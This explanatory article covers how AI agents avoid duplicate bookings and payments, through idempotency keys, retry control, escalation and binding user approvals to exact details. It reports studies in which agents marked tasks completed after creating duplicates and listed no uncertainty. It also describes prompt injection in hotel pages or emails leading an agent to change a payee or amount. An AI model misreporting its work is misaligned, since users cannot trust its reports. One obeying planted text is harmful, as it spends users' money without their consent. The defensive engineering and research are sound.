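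HTTP, the protocol that browsers and most online services use, makes this distinction between types of request. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) cites the current standard, RFC 9110, which defines a type of request as idempotent if "the intended effect on the server of multiple identical requests" is the same as the effect of one. GET (which fetches a record), PUT (which replaces one) and DELETE (which removes one) meet this definition. POST, the usual way to create a booking or payment, does not. The definition covers only the intended effect, so developers still have to build each operation to match it. Shopify, which runs software for online shops, tells developers that update and delete requests are generally idempotent, but warns of exceptions.

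Idempotence also doesn't protect against changes made between the first call and the repeat. If the agent cancels a booking, Ana reinstates it, and a delayed copy of the cancellation then arrives, the hotel may cancel the booking again.

According to AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, it is fairly simple to perform an action at most once or at least once. The agent can book at most one room by sending a single request and never repeating it, or at least one by resending the request until the hotel confirms. Ana wants exactly one room, which is harder. Brooker (2014) suspected that no solution works for every kind of side effect, but found that making operations idempotent works well in practice. Li credits this approach partly to a 2012 essay by the software architect Pat Helland about systems that must handle repeated messages. If the hotel can recognise repeats, the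 agent can keep sending the request until it gets an answer without booking Ana a second room.

### How a key works, step by step

The hotel recognises a repeat by its idempotency key. For Ana's room, the process would go like this:

1. Ana approves the room. The harness generates a random key for this booking and saves it.
2. The harness sends the booking request with the key attached.
3. The hotel's system looks for the key among those it has received from Ana's account. It finds no match, so it records the key as pending, along with the details of the request.
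4. The system books the room, charges the card, and saves its reply with the key.
5. The reply gets lost, so the harness sends the same request again with the same key.
6. The system finds the key and returns the saved reply, with the original booking number. It doesn't book or charge anything.

If the first request never reached the hotel, the system receives the key for the first time at step 5 and books the room then. The harness can follow the same procedure in both cases, so it doesn't need to determine whether the first request arrived.

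The key should be random and long enough that nobody will generate the same one by accident. Jena and colleagues recommend a UUID, a standard format for such identifiers. They also warn that an attacker who guesses a weak key might retrieve another customer's saved reply, which is a good reason to look up each key together with the customer's account. AWS advises against using a timestamp as the key, because clocks differ and two clients may send requests at the same moment. *Idempotent requests*, a developer guide from the payment company Stripe, advises against putting email addresses or other personal data in keys.

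A service could also respond to a repeated request by reporting that the booking already exists. That would prevent a second booking, but Featonby objects that the caller can't tell whether its own request created the booking or an earlier one did. An agent might conclude that somebody else has taken the room and look for another hotel. AWS therefore returns a reply with the same meaning as the first. The wording can differ, because a server that was "pending" at the first request may be "running" by the second. If a service does return a duplicate error after a retry, AWS's *Idempotency and retries* recommends treating it as a success, since the first attempt usually worked.

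There is still no official standard for sending idempotency keys. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, took up the Idempotency-Key header as a working-group project in 2021. The previous draft was due to expire on 18 April 2026, and Jena and colleagues published the current working draft on 22 October. It expires in April 2027 unless they update it, and the wording on how to answer a repeated request is still open for discussion. Stripe and several other payment companies already use a header with this name. PayPal uses its own header and Square puts the key in the body of the request, so a harness has to send the key the way each service requires.

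### Changed details, simultaneous requests and crashes

The table compares the draft's recommendations with the first version of Stripe's API, the interface through which other programs use its service.

| What the service receives | IETF draft | Stripe API v1 |
|---|---|---|
| A new key | Executes the request | Executes the request and saves the result |
| The same key and details, after the first request has finished | Returns a reply consistent with a completed request | Returns the saved reply, even if it was a server error |
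| The same key, while the first request is in progress | Returns a conflict error | Saves no result for the conflicting request, so the client can retry |
| The same key with different details | Returns an error | Returns an error |
| A key the service no longer remembers | Depends on the service's published policy | Treats it as a new request |

If the first attempt at a Stripe payment ends in an internal error, every retry with the same key returns that error, so the agent cannot complete the payment by retrying. A new key would let Stripe execute the request again, which could charge the card a second time if the first attempt had already charged it. The agent should therefore check the payment's status before using a new key. In version 2 of its API, Stripe tries to finish work that failed or stopped partway, and returns an updated reply.

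Returning an error when the details change is particularly useful with language models, which may alter a request when they retry it. Suppose the agent requests one night, gets a timeout and then requests two nights with the same key. If the hotel returned the saved reply, the agent might treat both nights as booked. Featonby considers it safest to assume that the customer wanted something different, so AWS rejects the changed request.

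To detect a change, the service can compare every detail or only selected ones. If it compared everything, it would reject a retry in which the model had only reworded a note about a late arrival. If it ignores the note, the retry succeeds, but the hotel never sees the new wording. The selected details should include at least the dates, the room, the price and the guest.

Two copies of a request can also arrive at almost the same moment. If the service looks up the key for both copies before recording it for either, it treats both as new and the hotel books two rooms. The service can prevent this by locking the key when the first copy arrives, or by setting its database to reject duplicate keys. It then returns a conflict error for the second copy, and the harness should wait and retry with the same key.

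A crash is harder to handle. If the hotel's system books the room and crashes before saving the key, the next attempt looks new and produces a second booking. If it marks the key as completed first and crashes before booking, the next attempt returns a success message for a room that nobody has reserved. Featonby solves this by saving the key and making the booking in one database operation that either succeeds entirely or changes nothing.

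That works only for changes in the hotel's own database. Brandur notes in *Implementing Stripe-like Idempotency Keys in Postgres* that requests are easier to make idempotent when they change only local data. Charging Ana's card involves another company, and the hotel's database can't reverse that charge if the booking fails, so the hotel needs to send the payment company a key too. If the hotel's system restarts and finds Ana's booking still pending, it can repeat the charge with the same payment key, receive the result of the original charge and finish the booking.

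### When keys expire

Services can't keep every key forever, because storage costs money and old keys might eventually collide with new ones. How long they keep keys varies widely. Chargebee, a billing company, recognises repeats for 30 minutes. Stripe may remove keys once they are at least 24 hours old, and Lead Bank keeps them for 48 hours. Featonby says AWS keeps the key for a rented server as long as the server exists, plus an interval for late requests.

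After a key expires, a retry can cause the duplicate that the key was supposed to prevent. If Ana closes her laptop after the timeout and the agent resumes 30 hours later, a service with Stripe's rule may treat the old key as new and book another room. The same could happen if the agent waits overnight for her permission to retry. A harness should therefore save the time of the first attempt and stop automatic retries before the key expires. The IETF draft requires services to publish their expiry policy, which gives the harness a deadline.

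### Where the key comes from

Instead of creating a key and keeping it, the harness can use a simpler method and compute the key from the request's contents, so that identical requests have identical keys. An AWS tool for developers does this with selected parts of a request and treats matching requests within a set period as duplicates. But Featonby explains that the method fails when a customer wants two of the same thing. Two identical requests to create a database table within seconds are probably a mistake, but a customer who sends two identical requests for a server may need two servers.

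Hotels have the same problem. If Ana asks for two identical rooms for herself and a colleague, the second request produces the same key as the first. The hotel returns the first booking again, and the agent may report two successes although only one room is booked. The opposite error can also occur. If the key is computed partly from a note, and the agent rewords the note when it retries, the key changes and the hotel treats the retry as a new booking. Shortening the period in which matching requests count as duplicates helps the customer who wants two rooms, but gives less protection against late retries.

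The model could make up a key instead, which works if it reuses the same key when it retries. In Li's tests, some agents added "-retry1" to the original key. The new key didn't link the retry to the original request, so it couldn't prevent a duplicate even on the first retry.

The same mistake can occur in ordinary software. AWS describes programs that save their progress and, after an interruption, rerun from the start, skipping the steps they have already completed. If such a program generates a random key outside a saved step, each rerun produces a different key. AWS therefore tells developers to generate the key once, in a step whose result the program saves, and to use that key for every attempt.

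Automatic retries inside a software library don't fully prevent a second booking or charge either. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* describes a library that retries failed requests with an idempotency key and waits longer after each failure. AWS's command-line tool creates a key if the caller hasn't supplied one and reuses it for its own retries. But if the tool stops retrying and reports a timeout, the model may call it again, and the tool will treat that call as a new request and create a new key. The harness therefore needs to supply the same key for both calls.

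The most reliable method is for the harness to create and store a key for each action the user wants. When Ana approves two rooms, the harness records two intended bookings and gives each a random key. If a request for the first room times out, the harness uses that room's key for every retry, even if the model supplies a different one. Li recommends that harnesses replace the model's keys this way.

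| How the key is made | Ana wants one room and the first reply gets lost | Ana wants two identical rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Computed from the request's contents | One room, if the retry is identical | One room |
| Made up by the model for each attempt | Two rooms | Two rooms |
| Saved by the harness for each intended booking | One room | Two rooms |

The harness still has to work out which intended booking a call belongs to. If the model requests a room again after a timeout, it may be retrying the first booking or making the second. Ana's confirmation helps because it sets the number of rooms. If she approved one room and the harness has already sent a request for it, another request for the same room is either a retry, which needs the old key, or an extra booking, which needs her approval. If she approved two, the harness can require the model to label each call with the booking it is for.

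*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) proposes building some of this into the tools. In this design, tools that change something require a key from the caller, and each tool's description lists the fields that form it. To distinguish two identical rooms, one of those fields would have to identify the intended booking, for example by an approval number. After the action, the tool also reads the affected record and compares it with the agent's intended result. A key alone can't show whether the action was correct, because a repeated request returns the same reply either way.

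### What a key cannot prevent

An idempotency key doesn't stop wrong actions or ones the agent was manipulated into taking, so the agent may still book the wrong night. Correcting the mistake is a new action and needs a new key, because the service will reject the old key if it is sent with different dates.

A key works only with the service that receives it. Suppose the agent gets a timeout from one travel site, assumes the site is broken and books the same hotel through another. Even if both sites handle keys correctly, neither can detect the other's request, so Ana may pay twice. The harness can prevent this by treating the room as a single intended booking across all sites, and blocking an attempt on a second site until the outcome of the first is clear. Duplicates can also occur between a travel site and the hotel. If the site recognises repeated requests from the agent but sends its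 own requests to the hotel without a key, retrying after a timeout can still book two rooms.

Jena and colleagues caution that a client must know a service's rules before assuming that the service will use an idempotency key. A service that doesn't support keys may ignore the header and execute both requests without warning the agent. The harness therefore needs to know the tool contract, meaning what the service guarantees about a call, including whether it accepts keys and whether the client can check or undo the result.

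Most email and web forms offer no way to attach a key. Li's simulated mail service likewise creates a new email for every successful call, and its search of sent mail runs two minutes behind. In a browser, an agent that clicks "Book now" can't add a header to the request as a program could. Some websites put a one-time token in the form to catch double clicks, but an agent that reloads the page and fills in the form again will probably get a new token.

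### When the service accepts no key

Without a key, the harness can still record that it is about to send an email, wait until the record is safely stored, and only then send it. If the harness crashes and finds an unfinished entry when it restarts, it doesn't automatically retry the email. AWS offers this as an "at-most-once" setting for actions such as charging a card or sending a text message, and tells developers to turn off retries as well, because the setting applies separately to each attempt. Even with retries off, if the harness crashes after storing the record but before sending the message, nobody receives anything. AWS's documentation therefore overstates the guarantee when it says the combination makes the step run exactly once. The record also doesn't cover actions taken by Ana herself or by another agent for her.

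Some services check for duplicates without a key. A database can refuse to add a second row with the same identifier, or a hotel can reject a second booking for the same guest and night. After such a rejection, the agent should compare the existing booking with the one it wanted before reporting success, because the conflict may be with a booking that Ana made last month for different dates that overlap by one night.

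A natural identifier, such as an order number, can serve as an idempotency key if the client generates it. In a software tutorial, dburriss describes a shop where the client generates the order number and sends the order to a web address containing that number. The shop's database allows each number only once, so a repeated request can't create a second order.

If the hotel doesn't enforce unique numbers but has a field for the customer's reference, the agent can put a random code there. The code won't stop a duplicate booking, but after a timeout the agent can search for the code and avoid confusing Ana's room with her partner's. Featonby recommends labelling records with the request's identifier for the same reason. An agent can also include a reference in an email and look for it in the sent folder, although a message that isn't there yet may still be sent later.

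If these checks leave the outcome unclear, the agent has to choose between risking a duplicate and risking that nothing happened. Let s be the chance that the first request has taken effect or still will, D the loss from a duplicate, and M the loss from leaving the action undone. Resending is better than giving up when

s × D < (1 − s) × M

Suppose that s is 50 per cent. A second non-refundable room would cost Ana £95, and having no room would cost her £40 because she would have to find one at short notice. Resending the booking request has an expected loss of £47.50 and giving up has one of £20, so the agent shouldn't resend it. Ana can do better than either option by phoning the hotel, as long as the call takes less than £20 of her time and the staff can see whether her request went through. But the agent should resend an email telling 12 guests that dinner has moved to 8, because a second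 copy is a minor annoyance, worth perhaps £1, while guests who arrive at the wrong time might spoil an evening worth £50.

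## How often do agents repeat an action, and what stops them?

In simulated tests, agents running the most capable current models almost never repeated an action when only the reply was lost, but they repeated it more than half the time when the first request was still in progress. Ana's agent would see the same timeout in both cases.

### Where the repeats come from

Ana's booking request passes through several layers of software, each of which can retry it. The model proposes the booking, the harness passes the call to a tool wrapper (the code that turns it into a request the hotel's system accepts), and a network library sends the request. If the hotel's system doesn't answer, the library may send the request several more times before it reports a failure. The wrapper receives only that one report and may call the library again, and the harness may then call the wrapper again.

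The attempts multiply across layers, so if each of these three layers makes up to four attempts, the hotel could receive 64 requests before an error reaches the model. The average is much lower. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026), which studies ordinary software, considers three layers that each retry up to three times when half of all requests fail. Each layer then makes 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875 attempts on average, so the hotel would receive an average of up to about 6.6 requests (1.875³).

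*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes how retries multiply when an agent has trouble reaching the company that hosts its model. Retries of each request, retries of the whole loop and repeated rounds of waiting can together last tens of minutes. One solution it considers is a single function that controls all retries, based on the type of error, the number of attempts so far and the time elapsed.

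A harness may also restart an interrupted task. *LongSearchEval* (2026) describes a web research agent that never retries web requests automatically but can resume a saved run up to three times. Repeating a search does no harm, but an agent that repeats a purchase might buy the item twice. AWS's software for long-running programs reruns an interrupted step by default, so developers have to make each step safe to repeat.

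Ordinary programs can have all of these layers except the model. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) tested agents in which the model received each tool error and decided whether to retry or switch tools. Agents built with LangChain, a popular toolkit, had the highest retry rate, at 24 per cent. According to tianpan.co's *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* (2026), a model may also repeat a successful call because it judges the result unsatisfactory.

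If one agent delegates a booking to another, both may retry it. AWS recommends that the first agent pass on its idempotency key, or one computed from it, so that the service can treat requests from either agent as the same booking.

### Li's experiment

The most detailed measurements come from LIMBO, the test environment Li built for *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*. It simulates six services, for social media posts, customer charges, support tickets, email, data storage and software releases. In a typical task, the agent charges two or three customers for an invoice and emails the finance department. The agent can't question the user but can ask a simulated human operator for help.

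Nearly every run contains one of 12 types of fault. Some are clear, such as an outage or a request to slow down. Others are ambiguous, such as a timeout that looks the same whatever happened to the request. One version of this timeout is a late commit, in which a request appears to have failed but takes effect afterwards, here 90 seconds after the agent sent it. The network can also deliver a successful request twice without an error.

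LIMBO keeps a ledger of everything that actually happened, so Li could count duplicates without relying on the agents' reports. He tested nine models from five companies in a simple harness, and some of them also in Codex CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI and Hermes, which developers use for real work. The experiment had 25,930 runs in total. The table shows how often eight of the models duplicated an action in the simple harness. It leaves out the ninth, an older model that completed only part of the test.

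| What happened | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| The service acted, but the reply got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| The service acted but returned a server error | 8% | 47% |
| The service acted late | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 75% |

After a lost reply, the frontier models usually checked the service's records, saw that the action had taken effect and continued without repeating it. The weaker models were more likely to resend the request without checking, especially after a server error, which sounds more like a definite failure than a timeout does.

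The same careful behaviour failed when the original action went through late. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a LinkedIn post and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, published the announcement again and reported the task as completed. The original post then appeared as well.

Waiting before the retry didn't help either, at least the way agents did it. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a late request created a duplicate. Almost all were using services whose records lag, and they waited only as long as the documented lag. For instance, the simulated mail service's records run two minutes behind. If it sends an email 90 seconds late, the email may not appear for three and a half minutes, so an agent that checks after two minutes finds nothing.

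When the network delivers a request twice, the agent sees an ordinary success and has no reason to check. Only an idempotency key on the first request, or an action that is safe to repeat, prevents a second effect. This explains why the frontier models did no better than the weaker ones.

Li separated the faults that an immediate check can resolve from those it can't. In the first group, differences between models accounted for 53 per cent of the variation in duplicates that his statistical analysis could explain. In the second, the tool contract accounted for 81 per cent and the model for only 8 per cent. The harness made little difference, with agents duplicating actions in 26 to 30 per cent of runs in all four harnesses.

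When the service had never executed the request, the agents completed the task in 99 per cent of runs and created a duplicate in only 0.6 per cent, so they weren't simply reluctant to give up. But they couldn't tell from the timeout whether the service had never executed the request or its reply had been lost, and they usually took the same first step in both cases.

Each task also included a sentence telling the agent to perform every action exactly once. When Li removed it, duplicates rose from 12 to 22 per cent on faults that a check can resolve, and from 58 to 71 per cent on late commits. A traveller asking for a hotel room wouldn't normally add that sentence, so the rates in the table may be too low for everyday requests. A harness could add the sentence automatically.

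### Why checking can't be enough

Li proves that no amount of checking can fully solve the problem of late commits. Suppose Ana's request times out, the hotel doesn't accept keys, and her agent always gets her a room within ten minutes if the original request was lost. To do this, the agent has to send a second request within those ten minutes.

Now suppose the original request is slow and will book a room after 15 minutes. For the first ten minutes, the hotel's records look the same as if the request had vanished, so the agent sends the second request, as it would in that case. When the original request takes effect, Ana has two rooms.

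The same argument works for any deadline. If the agent always finishes within time T when the original request is lost, and the records lag by λ, then any request delayed by more than T + λ leads to a duplicate. A more capable model can't avoid this, because the proof assumes only that the agent acts on what it can observe.

The agent can avoid a duplicate booking by accepting that Ana will sometimes have no room, or by asking someone who has more information. If it knows the longest time, Δ, that the hotel could still take to process a request after a timeout, it can also wait for Δ plus the lag in the hotel's records, λ, and then check them. If the hotel abandons requests 90 seconds after a timeout and its records lag by two minutes, the agent needs to wait three and a half minutes. But few services publish such a limit, and without one the agent can't know when it is safe to stop waiting.

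Li's second proof shows that reusing one key is enough to book exactly one room. The agent attaches a key to its first request and resends the same request with that key until it receives a reply. Every copy carries the key, including the slow original and any copy that the network makes, so the hotel books at most one room. Because the agent doesn't stop until the hotel confirms, the hotel also books at least one. The proof assumes that the hotel executes each key at most once and that an interrupted batch resumes where it stopped.

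### Keys compared with waiting

In LIMBO's original version, only two of the 11 kinds of write that are unsafe to repeat accepted a key. Li then changed the services so that all 11 did, and mentioned this in the tool descriptions. Across four models, the duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 per cent overall, from 61 to 9 per cent for late commits, and from 74 to 7 per cent for requests delivered twice. Agents used a key in 98 per cent of the runs with a fault, so most of the benefit came from offering one.

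The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent left the key off its first request or changed it for the retry. After late commits, agents resent a request with its original key 432 times and never created a duplicate. In another 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68 per cent of those led to duplicates. Adding a key only after a timeout doesn't prevent this, because the service can't match the retry to the first request. When the harness attached the keys automatically, agents completed 99 per cent of tasks without repeating anything.

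tianpan.co suggests that software identify a call by its position in the agent's work, such as step four of a particular run, so that the key stays the same even if the model rewords the request. But the step number may change if the agent revises its plan after an error. A key saved for each booking that Ana approved, as described above, doesn't have this weakness.

Li also tested harnesses that waited for a set time after the original request and then checked the records before allowing a retry. The table shows how often agents finished the task with no duplicates, first when late requests always took 90 seconds and then when the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours.

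| Remedy | Success with a 90-second delay | Success with a varying delay | Average time with a varying delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 1 minute, then check | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 2 minutes, then check | 99% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
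| Offer keys on every write | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |
| Offer keys and attach them automatically | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

Waiting two minutes did slightly better than using keys when every delay was 90 seconds, because agents sometimes misused the keys. Waiting is therefore a good remedy when a service guarantees a short maximum delay. When delays varied, even an hour's wait covered only 82 per cent of them, and Ana would probably want to know sooner than that whether she has a place to stay. The exact figures for varying delays depend on the distribution Li chose, but any fixed wait will fail for requests that take longer.

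### Automatic retries

Many network libraries retry automatically because this handles brief faults in ordinary reads, but it is harmful for writes without keys. When Li had the software retry timeouts and server errors up to three times without telling the model, the share of tasks that agents completed with no duplicates fell from 72 to 50 per cent. When a reply was lost, the software repeated the action before the model could check whether the first attempt had worked. Even the frontier models did little better than the weakest one with these retries.

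*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in simulated business software. In its tests, the service carried out an action but its reply was lost, and the harness resent failed calls up to three times. This produced duplicates in 53 per cent of trials with two small open models. With two larger commercial models, the rate was 51 per cent for GLM-5.2 and 66 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In LIMBO, where Gemini could check before retrying, its rate was 14 per cent on faults that a check could resolve. The tasks differed, but the comparison suggests that automatic retries can cause many duplicates that a model would otherwise avoid.

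In the two tasks that involved payments, automatic retries with the small models duplicated a subscription charge in 60 per cent of trials and a wire transfer in 35 per cent. Both services accepted keys, and neither payment was duplicated when the harness supplied them. Overall, attaching keys to every call only reduced duplicates from 53 to 45 per cent, because most of the other services ignored them. In a later test with the commercial models, Sah and colleagues added support for keys to every service, and duplicates fell to zero. The agents also recovered from the fault in 97 per cent of the trials they could complete without a fault.

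In four workflows where a fault interrupted an action with several parts, neither plain retries nor a key on each call recovered any tasks, and checking before retrying recovered only 26 per cent. In LIMBO, by contrast, keys eliminated duplicates in half-finished batches because the service resumed each batch where it had stopped. When a travel site that sells a flight and hotel in one call fails after booking the flight, a key helps only if the site can identify what it has already booked and continue with the hotel.

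*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested retries by an agent that registered customers and recorded invoices in a simulator. When the prompt told the agent to retry without checking or using keys, it produced duplicates in 20 to 76 per cent of runs, depending on how often faults occurred. When the software checked first and used keys, the agent produced duplicates in 0 to 20 per cent of runs. The comparison is somewhat biased towards checking, since few developers would tell an agent not to check.

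It may be better not to retry at all. In a separate test by the same researchers, an agent that checked and never retried succeeded in about 80 per cent of runs and produced duplicates in about 20 per cent. One that checked and then retried if necessary succeeded in about 72 per cent and produced duplicates in about 28 per cent. The test covered one task and one model, so the difference may be due to chance, but each retry does create another chance of error.

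### Asking a person

One of LIMBO's social media platforms has no way to list recent posts, so an agent can't check whether a post went through. Yet frontier models created fewer duplicates there than on services they could check. Among writes that accepted no key, they duplicated 13 per cent on that platform, compared with 28 per cent on services with up-to-date records and 31 per cent on services whose records lagged.

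Li attributes this to escalation, meaning referring the problem to a person. The agents asked the simulated operator for help in 87 per cent of the runs where they had no way to check. When records were available, the agents usually relied on the records, even though a late request wouldn't yet appear in them. This suggests that agents should treat an empty search after a timeout as inconclusive and ask for help if the service can't rule out a late request. It doesn't mean that services should hide their records.

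The simulated operator is unusually helpful because its answers are always correct and it replies after 15 minutes, by which time a request delayed by 90 seconds has taken effect. A hotel receptionist, by contrast, might look at the same incomplete records as the agent. In another test, the operator never replied, and the duplicate rate stayed about the same, at 26 per cent compared with 28. Agents rarely depended on an answer in that test because they could check the records in most of the tasks.

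A safety feature can also make an agent less likely to ask its operator. Li tested a guard that checked for an existing effect before allowing a retry, and notified the model that it would check. After late commits, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 3 per cent of runs with the guard, compared with 12 per cent without it, and its duplicate rate rose from 50 to 71 per cent. The guard's check was no better at detecting requests in progress than the model's own check. Li therefore recommends that such software report the outcome to the model as unknown, without any promise to resolve it.

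The harness should probably decide when to ask, because the models showed no sign of taking more care with irreversible messages. The rate of re-sending without checking was 9.6 per cent of runs for irreversible messages and 6.3 per cent for reversible ones, a difference that could be due to chance. If a call without a key has an ambiguous outcome and nobody can rule out a late commit, the harness can block the model from repeating it until the user or an operator decides. It could show Ana the hotel's phone number and a warning that her booking may still go through.

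### Duplicates that agents don't report

In the main experiment, 1,279 runs produced a duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90 per cent of these runs. In 80 per cent, it also listed no action as uncertain, although the final report had a field for this. A user reading such a report would have no reason to look for a second charge.

The agent often has no way to detect that an action was repeated. If the network delivers a payment twice, the agent receives one success response. If the first request times out but goes through late, the agent has a record of the timeout and the retry, so it can tell the user about both. The harness can do this more reliably by keeping its own list of ambiguous outcomes and adding them to the final report. For example, Ana's report might say, "Room booked. The first attempt timed out, so check your card for a second £95 charge." The harness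 could also search the hotel's records again the next day, when most late requests should have appeared, and alert her if it finds two bookings, while the hotel might still agree to cancel one.

### Choosing the right key

Agents in LIMBO usually reused keys correctly, but they may use the wrong one if they see several. An agent's history might contain the keys for both Ana's flight and her hotel. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested this by asking models to make a single decision after a timeout. The prompt explained how the service handled keys and showed the valid key from the original request. Some versions also showed an invalid key, called a decoy.

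Under Liu and colleagues' rule, a retry is justified if it uses a valid key for the same operation and details, or if the evidence proves that the first attempt has ended without any effect and can't take effect later. A search that returns no results meets neither condition. A retry without a valid key or such proof is unjustified even if it works because the first attempt did fail, since the agent couldn't have known about the failure.

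GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, reused the valid key in all 40 decisions when there was no decoy. With a decoy, its results varied considerably depending on how the decoy was described.

| Description of the decoy | Used the valid key | Used the decoy | Left the problem unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
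| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

Luna used the valid key in 27 of 120 decisions with three other phrasings that called the decoy a recovery key, and in 113 of 120 with three neutral phrasings. The word "recovery" may have made the decoy sound like the right key to use after a failure. Two larger models in the same family, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time in the original test. Even so, Luna's mistakes are another reason to have the harness attach the stored key, especially with cheaper models.

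The order of the options also mattered when the prompt offered no key and gave little information about how reliable the search was. GPT-5.6 Terra and the older GPT-5.4 chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" was listed first. Liu and colleagues don't say which behaviour was better, but the order of the options shouldn't affect a decision about a payment.

Testing a single decision can also give a misleading impression of how a model behaves over a longer task. In one of the researchers' supporting tests, GPT-5.6 Sol left the problem unresolved in all 128 decisions, which avoided duplicates. In LIMBO, where it could take up to 40 steps, the same model created duplicates after 65 per cent of late commits. The tasks and settings differed, but a model that is cautious at first may retry later if the task remains unfinished.

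### From simulations to real bookings

All of these studies used simulated services, so none of them counted duplicate bookings or charges that agents made for real customers. Most of the tasks came from software development and business operations. The customer charges in LIMBO and the subscription and wire transfer in *UndoBench* were the closest to Ana's booking. *RetryBench* used only four tasks, all from software development.

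The experimenters also decided which faults occurred and how often. The duplicate rate of 56 per cent applies only after late commits, and most payments go through without a fault, so it isn't the share of all payments that agents duplicate. To estimate that share, one would multiply how often each fault occurs in practice by its duplicate rate and add up the results.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments, and ten time out even though the card is charged. In eight cases the reply was lost, and in two the charge went through late. These counts are invented for illustration. At the frontier models' rates from LIMBO, the expected number of duplicates is 8 × 0.005 + 2 × 0.56, or about 1.2. Nearly all of that comes from the two late charges, so a company needs to know how often its payments take effect late, even if this seems rare. If a network library retried automatically and the service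 didn't accept idempotency keys, all ten payments could be duplicated.

Payment companies and travel sites could use their own records to measure how often agents repeat a payment or booking. They could compare when each request timed out with when the charge or booking took effect, and look for matching purchases that an agent made within a few hours of each other. Some of these would be deliberate, such as two rooms for two colleagues, so the companies would have to check them against what customers had approved.

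## How can a system ensure that only the approved action runs?

Ana now asks her agent to find a hotel in Porto for two nights in June. It proposes a non-refundable room at the Hotel Aurora for €240, and she says yes. Her approval protects her only if software outside the model compares the agent's next request with what she approved and holds back the request if they differ.

### How planted text changes a call

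The agent reads hotel pages, reviews and emails, any of which may contain a prompt injection. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* warns that an agent on Amazon's Bedrock service will comply with instructions in the information it retrieves, even if they call for actions the user didn't intend. A manipulated agent might change the payee, raise the amount, pay twice or add a recipient to an email.

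AWS recommends asking the user to confirm such actions. Bedrock returns the details of the proposed call with a unique ID, and the user's answer goes back with the same ID, which links the approval to that call.

An idempotency key doesn't check a request against what Ana approved, so if planted text has already changed the payee or the amount in the first request, the payment goes through. The key stops an exact repeat and, if the service compares details, a later request that uses the same key with different details. A repeat with a new key still results in a second payment.

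### Tying the approval to exact details

The harness can store the details Ana approved and check each request against them before sending it. For a hotel room, these include the hotel, room type, dates, number of rooms, total price, cancellation terms and the account that receives the money. For an email, they include every address, the text and the attachments.

A mailing list can gain members between approval and sending, and someone can edit a file without renaming it. The harness should therefore store individual addresses and a hash of each file, not just the names of lists and files. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the contents do.

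The comparison also has to treat "240 EUR" and "€240.00" as the same price. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 324 pairs of calls with the same effect and 324 pairs with different effects. Rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent calls that went unmatched from 13.9 to 0.9 per cent, and no different actions were seen to be matched in the test. The system rejects a call if it is unclear which action the call describes.

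Suppose Ana approves a booking for one room at the Hotel Aurora from 4 to 6 June for €240. Her approval lasts 15 minutes and can be used once. The table shows what happens if the agent's next request differs, assuming that the hotel's system accepts keys and compares details.

| The agent's request | With a key only | With a key and a stored approval |
|---|---|---|
| The approved room, for the first time | Books the room | Books the room and uses up the approval |
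| The same request after a timeout, with the same key | Returns the first result | Returns the first result |
| The same request with a new key | Books a second room for another €240 | Blocks the second booking |
| The same room for €265, as a first request | Books at €265 | Asks Ana about the extra €25 |
| The same room for €265, with a key already used for €240 | Returns an error | Blocks the request and asks Ana if the agent still wants the change |
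| A different hotel for €240, as a first request | Books the other hotel | Asks Ana about the new hotel |
| Two rooms, as a first request | Books both | Asks Ana about the second room |
| The approved room, first requested after 20 minutes | Books the room | Asks Ana again |

Checking the agent's request doesn't help if the hotel recalculates the price when it receives the booking. The request should therefore include the quoted price or a quote number, so that the hotel can refuse the booking if the price has changed.

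A strict match would also interrupt Ana if the price fell to €225. A better rule would let her approve "up to €240", or up to €245 if she doesn't want to be asked about a small tax. A manipulated agent could spend up to that limit under the same approval, so avoiding a few questions may not justify a wide margin.

### Using an approval once

Some systems turn an approval into a token, a digital permit that works once. Xu and colleagues describe an agent with approval to transfer $500. The transfer succeeds but the reply gets lost, so the agent requests the transfer again. The system rejects the used token but issues a new one for the same approval, and another $500 leaves the account. Xu and colleagues call this "semantic replay" because the agent reuses the approval with a new token.

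To measure how often agents would create this problem, they gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions with uncertain outcomes, in a total of 10,152 runs. The agents proposed an equivalent call again in 39.8 per cent of runs. The rate was 58 per cent after a lost reply, 46 per cent after a timeout, 31 per cent after an ambiguous result and 24 per cent after a delegation or restart. These are rates of proposed calls, not completed duplicates, so they aren't comparable with the duplicate rates in Li's experiment.

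Xu and colleagues then tested several safeguards, including their own system, CapLease, on 282 workflows. The table shows how often each kind of failure got past them. AIRGuard checks whether the agent has authority for an action, and SUDP issues a single-use permit for an exact operation.

| Safeguard | Unauthorised first action | Changed details | New permit for a used approval | Same permit used twice |
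|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CapLease with an authority check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

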